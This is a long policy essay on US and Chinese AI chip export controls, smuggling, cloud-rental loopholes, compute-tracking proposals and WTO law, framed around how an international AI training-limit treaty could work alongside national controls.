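In 2023 BIS extended its chip export controls to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that BIS did this partly because it worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

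Belfield has described these rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer resells it abroad, and keep banned customers from renting equivalent chips. The rules provide no means of doing any of this.

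### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule for the whole world. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Everyone else fell into a middle group, which faced several limits:

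- a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence;
- a country could receive 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington;
- data center companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported in detail, but much of the world could not have the very largest data centers at all;
- approved American cloud companies could put no more than 25 percent of their AI chips in the middle group, and no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of its countries.

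The UAE was in the middle group, so the Emirati order for 10,000 H100s would have needed a licence, and five such orders would have filled the country's cap. A dishonest buyer could have set up several shell companies and bought 1,700 chips through each. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the rule also placed export controls on model weights for the first time. These controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

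The rule set out how a government in the middle group could double its cap, but gave it no way to join the eighteen countries in the top group. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all outside the top group, and several partners complained. The Carnegie Endowment recommended enlarging the top group and making the route into it clearer, but advised Washington to keep its bargaining power by not specifying the exact reforms it wanted.

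The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, without replacing it with another framework. The older controls on China and the Gulf remained. Just before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that separate deals with dozens of governments would overwhelm the officials negotiating them. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single deal, between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

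### Selling H200s to China for a fee

In December 2025 the administration reversed part of the policy towards China. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays the tariff before they go on to China. The chips presumably take this route because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

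Beijing then withheld approval for large imports of the chips because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, so by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping, without explaining why.

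Chinese companies want American chips, but their government has turned away most of those the United States was willing to sell. This is a problem for every plan that offers chips as a reward for joining a treaty.

### What Congress may add

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the three bills' terms.

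The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to align their own controls. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue this year. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where chips are. The package also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers.

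The Blackwell ban matters most for a treaty. The president can currently decide by licence which chips China may buy, as happened with the H200. A statutory ban would remove that choice, so American negotiators could not promise China the newest chips unless Congress agreed or the ban had expired.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's closest thing to a membership scheme is Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* put its membership at 24 in June 2026 and named 21 members:

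- **Americas:** Argentina, Costa Rica and the United States;
- **Europe:** the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
- **Middle East:** Israel, Qatar and the UAE;
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.

Taiwan takes part as a partner but has not signed, so the maker of most advanced chips is outside this group too.

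Members get modest benefits. The Atlantic Council describes "concierge" services that help them buy American AI products. In June the State Department announced Pax Pass, which would speed members' shipments of AI goods through Panama with advance approval and cargo checks. Neither gives a member the right to buy a particular number of chips, or any chips at all if BIS refuses a licence.

It is also unclear how a country qualifies to join the group. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, noted early on that Germany was absent and that the Netherlands and Taiwan were only guests, though all three matter more to chip production than some of the founders. It concluded that Washington was choosing members based on their foreign policy. Germany and the Netherlands have since joined, which weakens the example, but CEPA's complaint that the group has no published entry criteria is harder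 to answer.

### How many chips get through

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). In May 2025 he had seen no evidence of it. Nobody knows how many chips are involved, and the best estimates measure different things.

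The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It extrapolated these figures from known smuggling cases. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of China's capacity for training AI models that year.

Epoch AI, a research group, built a database of allegations of chip smuggling to China from 2024 and 2025. The alleged shipments total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Some allegations may be false and some smuggling has surely gone unreported, so the total is a starting point for an estimate and could be too high or too low.

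In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Juniewicz used the OPCW's method of comparing both sides' trade figures. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Clerical errors can explain many mismatches in chemicals, but they are a less likely explanation for a gap this large and one-sided. China's customs officers presumably recorded the servers because Chinese law did not forbid the imports.

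The highest figure comes from *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. They say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be around a million H100s if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The number would be smaller for newer chips, which draw more power.

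Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why counting is hard. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip is accounted for, the rentals gave Chinese companies computing power, and such rentals were generally legal until a new American rule restricted them in November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

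### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. The reply includes a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, so it could not be mistaken for a chip in a Singapore data center.

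The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that such checks need no new hardware, kill switches or back doors. A smuggler could still keep a chip offline so that it never responds, but officials would then know which buyer to question, without waiting for an auditor to notice that chips are missing. Nvidia has begun to move in this direction. On 30 November it said that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

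A treaty inspectorate could use the same checks, which would be much cheaper than visiting every warehouse. The checks would not reveal who was using a chip or for what, and inspectors would need to know both to enforce a treaty that limited training.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of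 Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Many countries that have neither a chip industry nor a leading AI company have treated China's freely downloadable models as a fallback in case Washington cuts them off. Woodward and Rogoyski warned in August that Beijing could restrict later generations of these models. Copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, but these countries can't be sure of getting the next version.

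### How this differs from a treaty rule

Governments knew years in advance what the CWC's trade penalty would be and how to avoid it, but they could not have planned that way around American chip policy. The UAE came under licensing in 2023, was placed in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and became a founding member of Pax Silica that December. Israel also went from the middle group to founding member in those eleven months. There was no published standard for either country to meet. Their standing changed because a new administration in Washington had a different view of which countries were useful.

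The American government can also withdraw access quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

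The contrast is only partial, because the Diffusion Rule did set conditions on companies' conduct. A company that met security standards could exceed the chip caps, but this did not move its country up a group.

Discretion over export controls lets officials respond to a new smuggling route without asking 192 other countries, and offer chips in exchange for concessions on other subjects. But it gives the other side little reason to change its behaviour if good conduct brings no definite reward and the next administration may undo the bargain.

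### Four ways to combine a treaty with national controls

Suppose China has joined an AI treaty and Alibaba orders 10,000 Blackwell chips for a data center that the treaty's inspectors monitor. Whether Nvidia may fill the order depends on how the treaty handles national export controls.

**The treaty replaces American controls.** The inspectorate approves sales, and BIS has no power to refuse them. China would gain the most from this arrangement, but the United States seems very unlikely to agree to it. Inspectors could confirm that Alibaba stayed within a limit on training, but the chips would still strengthen China's economy and perhaps its armed forces, which American controls exist largely to prevent. The mood in Congress is also against it. At the December hearing, Scott said of chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny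 over AI and national security*). China would also have to drop its own new controls, which it may want to keep for the same reasons.

The treaty would require every member to forbid chip sales to non-members, but any member could be stricter. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would therefore still refuse an order from Alibaba, as it would today. The United States could accept this easily, because it would give up nothing and other suppliers would have to close gaps in their own export controls. China would have to stop its companies from selling advanced chips to non-members, while still being unable to buy the best ones.

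China might join anyway if the rest of the treaty were valuable enough. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would get a veto on the Executive Council and inspectors inside American data centers, and American companies would have to stay below the same training limit as Chinese ones. A government that fears losing the AI race might well prefer those terms to being able to buy Blackwell chips. China also joined the CWC at the start even though the Australia Group's controls still applied to it. But it would have no reason to sign an agreement that did little besides restrict trade.

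**The two run side by side.** The treaty has its own trade rule and doesn't address anyone else's. Alibaba then needs permission from both the inspectorate and BIS, and BIS refuses. The result for Alibaba is the same as if the treaty set an explicit minimum, but governments could dispute whether the refusal is allowed. China would argue that a member in good standing is entitled to buy, as Iran argued from Article XI, and the Senate would probably attach a condition denying it. This version is the easiest to sign because each government can interpret it in its own way. An explicit minimum would at least let the drafters limit when sales to members can be refused.

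**The treaty obliges suppliers to sell.** BIS must grant the licence unless the inspectorate has found that China broke the rules. This would give American policy a stated standard of conduct that earns access, which it now lacks. It is also the hardest promise for Washington to make, since it would have to supply a rival's industry for as long as the rival complied. The promise would also be limited in practice, because governments can grant licences but cannot easily make a company ship. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s while its licences were apparently still valid.

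A smaller obligation has better prospects. The United States might promise each member in good standing a yearly quota of older chips, installed only in declared data centers. It has already agreed to sell H200s to ten Chinese companies for a 25 percent fee, so it would be giving up the fee and the freedom to stop the sales in exchange for inspections. Congress would have to forgo the power to block each licence, which the AI Overwatch Act would give it. China would also have to want the chips. It may have refused the H200s partly because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, in which case a guaranteed quota would be worth more to it than the present licences. If it refused them only to protect its own chip makers, a quota would not help.

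The United States would probably not lift its controls on selling the newest chips to China, whatever the inspectors found, unless American leaders came to fear AI itself more than they fear China leading in it. China could still join if the treaty restrained American companies, which it cannot achieve by smuggling or by building its own chips. The most achievable combination seems to be a minimum for everyone with a guaranteed quota of older chips, and a schedule that raises the quota as inspections succeed. The Blackwell ban could lapse after 18 months, probably before anyone could negotiate such a treaty, but Congress may well renew it.

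### The case for keeping controls national

Many people in Washington think that the export controls are working and that the United States should not bargain away its lead in a treaty. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

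People who take this view see smuggling as a reason to enforce the controls better. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Location checks, a ban on Blackwell sales and limits on remote access would all close gaps without China's agreement.

The strongest argument for export controls is that a treaty would be hard to verify. If China bought chips as a treaty member and cheated, the United States would have sold it the chips it cheated with. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip that count its operations, are the least developed. They would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely enough. An export ban does not need these tools, because chips that never reach China do not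 have to be monitored there.

But chips do reach China, mostly through countries whose governments have no obligation to help the United States. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand can each decide how hard to look for missing servers. A treaty could require its members to look for them, although the CWC's record on national laws suggests that many would be slow to do so.

National controls can also change with domestic politics. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against it. Repeated use can also weaken the controls by giving other countries a reason to build their own technology. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could switch off GPS in a crisis, even though the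 two had been allies for decades.

The choice also depends on which danger worries a government most. Export controls may be enough if it worries mainly about what China would do with advanced AI. Scher and colleagues worry about superintelligence no matter who builds it, and American export controls don't limit what American companies may train in the United States.

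## Cloud access: renting chips across a border

A company that cannot import advanced chips can still rent them, as the Emirati buyer could under MIRI's draft. It sends its code and data to a data center abroad and downloads the result, so no chips cross the border for customs officers to stop. This problem did not arise for the Chemical Weapons Convention, because chemicals such as thiodiglycol cannot be used over a network.

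### How export law treated rented chips

American export law long treated renting out chips as a service rather than an export. A company that had exported chips to Malaysia could let a customer in Beijing log in and use them without this counting as another export. BIS took this position on cloud computing in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not count it as an export when a foreigner ran a program on an American server, provided that the user could not download the program or obtain its code.

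This made sense for a law about machines and designs, because a customer who rents a chip cannot take it apart or pass it on. But an AI company mainly wants a chip for its computing power, and renting gives it all of that power.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement. BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy Blackwell chips without a licence, but it could generally rent them from a Malaysian company that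 had bought them lawfully.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (*White House*, Stan, 2026).

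The law treats Kratsios's two allegations differently. Moonshot would have needed a licence to acquire the servers, wherever it put them. Under BIS's published opinions, renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand was apparently not an export. BIS now takes a stricter view of past arrangements like this, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls its assertions "contestable".

### What the November 2026 rule licenses

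The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately while the public comments on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

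The rule does this by requiring a licence for the chips, depending on who will use them, rather than by declaring that a rental is an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to any foreign data center that gives certain customers "a significant volume of computing power". These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), more than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide applications case by case.

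The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count can cover several "linked" data centers if their operator runs them as one system. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips, however small the American share of a server's value.

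Chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. Under American export law, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, so it cannot protect itself by not asking.

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a laboratory in Beijing. If it was already renting them out when BIS published the rule, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If it signs the contract after publication, it needs a licence first. The company bought the chips lawfully and they stay in the same building, but the new use counts as a transfer within Malaysia. The American government has little direct power over a Malaysian company, so it relies on the company wanting to buy more chips.

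It also puts pressure on governments. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is part of a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. A treaty would instead oblige its members to police their own data centers.

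The rule still appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad and those chips have never left the United States.

### The first reported effects

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Faisal reports that the restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

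These forecasts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who spoke about a week after the rule took effect. The rule can hardly explain GLM-5.5's initial delay. American AI companies were also making it harder to distil their models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* treats the two measures as a combined setback, and their effects will be hard to separate. Even if the forecast for Moonshot is right, losing foreign data centers would slow the company but not stop it.

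TSMC's reported pause in shipments to Chinese chip designers is a separate matter. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) links it to the part of the rule on chip factories, which can no longer rely on a customer's own description of how powerful a chip is.

### Customer checks and the Remote Access Security Act

An earlier American plan would have covered data centers in Virginia. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed rules that would also have applied to foreign resellers and required reports when foreigners trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked the order a year later. By April 2026 Ansari was citing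 the order only as a precedent.

The idea has survived as a condition of particular sales. Under the January 2026 rule on H200s, a Chinese buyer must have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The list covers users located in those places and companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS learns who the intended users are before the chips are exported, which would not have happened under a general rule on cloud companies.

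Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip much as it controls exports, even when there is no shipment or transfer to license. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). In December 2026, Congress was still working on the subject through the chip package for the defence bill.

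### Renting enough chips for 10^24 FLOP

In practice an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, some 40 percent of its rated speed. One chip would therefore need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 694,000 hours, to reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 chips would need 29 days. (The earlier figure of a little over a day for 10,000 chips assumes that they run at full rated speed. At 40 percent they would take about three days.)

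Rental prices vary with the provider, the length of the contract and demand. At an illustrative $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Buying 1,000 H100s would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, excluding the building and electricity. Many companies that could never afford to buy the chips could therefore rent them for a training run of this size.

A thousand H100s are above the American licence threshold, but 750 are below it and would finish the run in 39 days. The threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once but not how long it uses them, so a customer that kept the 750 chips for a year could reach more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that limits training would need to count total use over time.

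Suppose, then, that a treaty also requires each provider to report any customer who uses more than 10^23 FLOP, or about 69,000 chip-hours. A customer could avoid both thresholds by dividing the job among providers that have no other Chinese customers:

| How the customer divides the job | Chips at each provider | Chip-hours at each | Above the American threshold? | Above the reporting threshold? |
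|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1,000 | 694,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two providers at once | 500 | 347,000 | No | Yes |
| Twelve providers at once | 83 | 58,000 | No | No |
| Twelve providers in turn | 700 | 58,000 | No | No |

Splitting a training run across twelve providers is awkward because the chips must constantly exchange results and the links between separate companies are slow. But methods for training over slow links are improving. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together for one large run.

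A customer can use the providers in turn with existing methods, training for three or four days with one, then saving the unfinished model and uploading it to the next. The whole job takes about six weeks, and no provider sees more than a twelfth of it. The American rule on linked data centers would probably not help, because the providers are competitors with no connection to each other.

Someone therefore has to add up each customer's use across providers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal limit. A treaty could require providers to send these counts to its inspectorate, which would combine them by customer. If providers reported everyone above 10^22 FLOP, a customer would have to split a 10^24 FLOP run across at least 100 providers to go unnoticed. But 10^22 FLOP is only about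 7,000 chip-hours, which would cost $14,000 to $21,000 at the same prices. Many university groups and small companies spend that much, so a threshold low enough to catch splitting would also cover many harmless customers.

### Who counts as a non-member's customer

Combining the counts works only if the inspectorate can tell which accounts belong together. If China stayed outside the treaty, a test based on nationality would shut out a Chinese doctoral student at a French university, who is no more likely than a French classmate to be working for Moonshot. It would also miss a Chinese company that hired a French engineer to open the account. A test based on location would shut out a French carmaker's office in Shanghai but let in a Chinese laboratory's subsidiary in Dublin. Customers can also disguise their location by routing traffic through another country.

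Ownership is the better test, and American officials chose it in November, looking at a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. It covers the subsidiary in Dublin but not the student. But a start-up can move its headquarters to Singapore while its researchers stay in Beijing, and investors can hide behind nominees. An independent Singaporean company might also train a model under contract for a laboratory in Shanghai. The American rule addresses this by covering computing power supplied "to or for" a listed company. A treaty should copy those words, though a provider often can't know whom its customer is working for.

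I would use ownership as the legal test and location as a reason to ask questions. A provider could require customers above the threshold to name their ultimate owners and the people in charge of the project, and to state its purpose. Ansari describes checks, modelled on those used by banks, that require much the same information.

Resellers need their own rule. A reseller might rent 5,000 chips wholesale and sell time on them to 50 customers, while the data center's owner sees only one account. The treaty could require resellers to identify and report their customers as if they owned the chips, and forbid owners from supplying resellers that refuse. It should also treat a parent company and all its subsidiaries as one customer. Otherwise a company could open twelve accounts with one provider, which is easier than finding twelve providers.

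A usage threshold protects most ordinary users from these rules, because someone who rents eight chips for a weekend uses fewer than 400 chip-hours. The American rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows. That exemption spares online shops, but it could be hard to police at a company like ByteDance, which runs recommender systems and also trains large language models. Its cloud provider would have to know which task a group of chips was running at a given moment.

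Using a chatbot should not count as renting chips, because the user sends questions to a model that someone else trained and controls. China's draft export controls do not restrict such use. But under this exemption, a company could send millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. Providers can look for signs of it in their traffic, but a clause on rented chips would not cover this practice.

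Members could also let outsiders rent chips that can run models but are poorly suited to training large ones. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text but not the constant updates that chips exchange during a large training run. A hospital in a non-member country could use such a group to run a medical model without the provider needing to inspect its work.

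### The cloud and the end-use certificate compared

A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out. It can see how many the customer is using, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them, and it already collects most of this information for billing. It can also cut the customer off within minutes. By contrast, a member that sells phosgene on an end-use certificate may never find out if the buyer lied, and cannot get the phosgene back.

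A cloud provider's records can also show what kind of work its chips are doing. Ansari reports that software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers have not systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work, and it does worse when a customer spreads training over several providers. If it misjudged 5 percent of 10,000 jobs, 500 jobs would either draw unfounded suspicion or escape a check they should have had. A provider could reasonably use the software to decide which customers to question, but not to cut them off automatically.

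The weakness of cloud controls is that the customer can keep the trained model. A model from a run of 10^24 FLOP might have about 100 billion parameters and fill 200 gigabytes. The customer could download it in less than half an hour over an ordinary commercial connection of one gigabit per second. If the provider then closes the account, the customer still has the model and can run it on far fewer chips than training required. Even if the provider closes the account on day 25 of a 29-day run, the customer may already have saved an almost complete copy and can finish training it elsewhere.

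Checking a model before it leaves the data center is more important than getting a promise from the renter beforehand. Members could require outsiders' large models to stay in the data center until the inspectorate approves their release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for monitoring models in use, with strong security to keep the weights inside. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the January 2026 rule on H200s already limits the transfer of model weights. But few companies would train their most valuable product in a data center if the inspectorate could refuse to release it. For many of them, such a rule would amount to a ban on renting, which some members may want.

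### Privacy and commercial objections

A cloud provider may hold its customers' medical records, source code and unreleased products. If providers had to watch for forbidden training, customers could reasonably fear that the provider or a foreign inspector would be able to read this material. Egan and Heim's proposal would reduce much of this concern, because counting chip-hours requires no access to data or code. A customer's name, owners and monthly chip-hours would be enough to detect most large runs.

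Even those totals are sensitive, because a register that combined them would show which companies were preparing large models and roughly when they might finish. Competitors and intelligence services would want to see it. The inspectorate could delete old records and store customers' names in coded form, decoding a name only when that customer's total crossed the limit. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since someone would have to hold the key to the code.

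The totals also can't show what the chips were doing. A weather service and an AI laboratory might use the same number of chip-hours, and an inspector might need to see some of the code to tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart discuss rerunning part of a customer's work in a data center that both sides trust, but they admit that building one would be very difficult. A treaty could have inspectors question the customer first and let them see code only if the answers did not match the records. The customer should be able to appeal before losing its account, unless the run is about to cross the limit.

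Providers object to the cost of checking who owns their customers. Finding the ultimate owner of a customer with layers of holding companies takes lawyers and time, and a provider that gets it wrong risks losing its supply of chips. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, but this separation would leave some chips idle when demand shifts. However, a customer spending more than $1 million has presumably already signed a contract and passed a credit check, so the extra work would fall mostly on complicated cases.

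Providers will also object that customers would go elsewhere. This is a strong objection to national rules, because a Chinese laboratory that an American provider turns away can try a provider in another country. A treaty would bind providers in every member country, and providers in non-member countries would have trouble getting chips. But customers could still turn to a non-member that makes its own chips, as China does. Huawei's output is still small, but every foreign company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips is a possible customer for Chinese ones.

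## The charge of discrimination, in trade law and in politics

A country barred from buying or renting advanced chips may argue that the ban breaks World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and also that it is unfair. The two complaints need different answers, because a ban that survives a legal challenge can still look to most of the world like a way for rich countries to stay ahead.

### The trade rules a chip ban would meet

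Most countries that an AI agreement might leave out belong to the WTO, including China, India, Israel, the UAE and Taiwan. The agreement could not take away their WTO rights, because a treaty binds only those that join it. Four articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, are relevant.

Under Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a WTO member that gives an advantage to goods going to one country must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods going to every other member. This rule, called most-favoured-nation treatment, covers export formalities as well as tariffs. If Japan shipped chips freely to Brazil but refused to ship them to India because India had not joined an AI treaty, it would seem to break the rule by making the advantage conditional on joining.

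**No export bans (Article XI).** Members may tax exports but generally may not ban them or limit them through quotas or licences. Treating all buyers equally badly is therefore no defence. (This article has no connection with Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention.)

**General exceptions (Article XX).** A member may depart from these rules for certain purposes, such as protecting human life or health, but not in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail" or that disguises a restriction on trade.

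**Security (Article XXI).** A member may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. It may also act to carry out its obligations under the UN Charter.

Cloud computing comes under a separate agreement on services, which has its own equal-treatment rule and similar exceptions. But that agreement mainly protects foreign companies that sell services. If a cloud company in Virginia turned away a Chinese laboratory, China would apparently have little basis for a complaint, because the laboratory is a customer. A treaty that forbade members to rent from data centers in non-member countries would be easier to challenge, because it would discriminate against foreign sellers.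 The American rule of November 2026 licenses the chips inside foreign data centers, so the rules on goods apply to it.

### China's complaint against the American chip controls

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip controls, China opened a WTO dispute known as DS615. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, analyses it in detail. China alleged that:

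- the United States treated chips bound for China worse than like chips bound elsewhere;
- its licensing rules restricted exports, contrary to Article XI;
- it told some companies to apply for licences before it had published the rule, and did not administer its controls impartially;
- it also broke WTO agreements on services, investment and patents.

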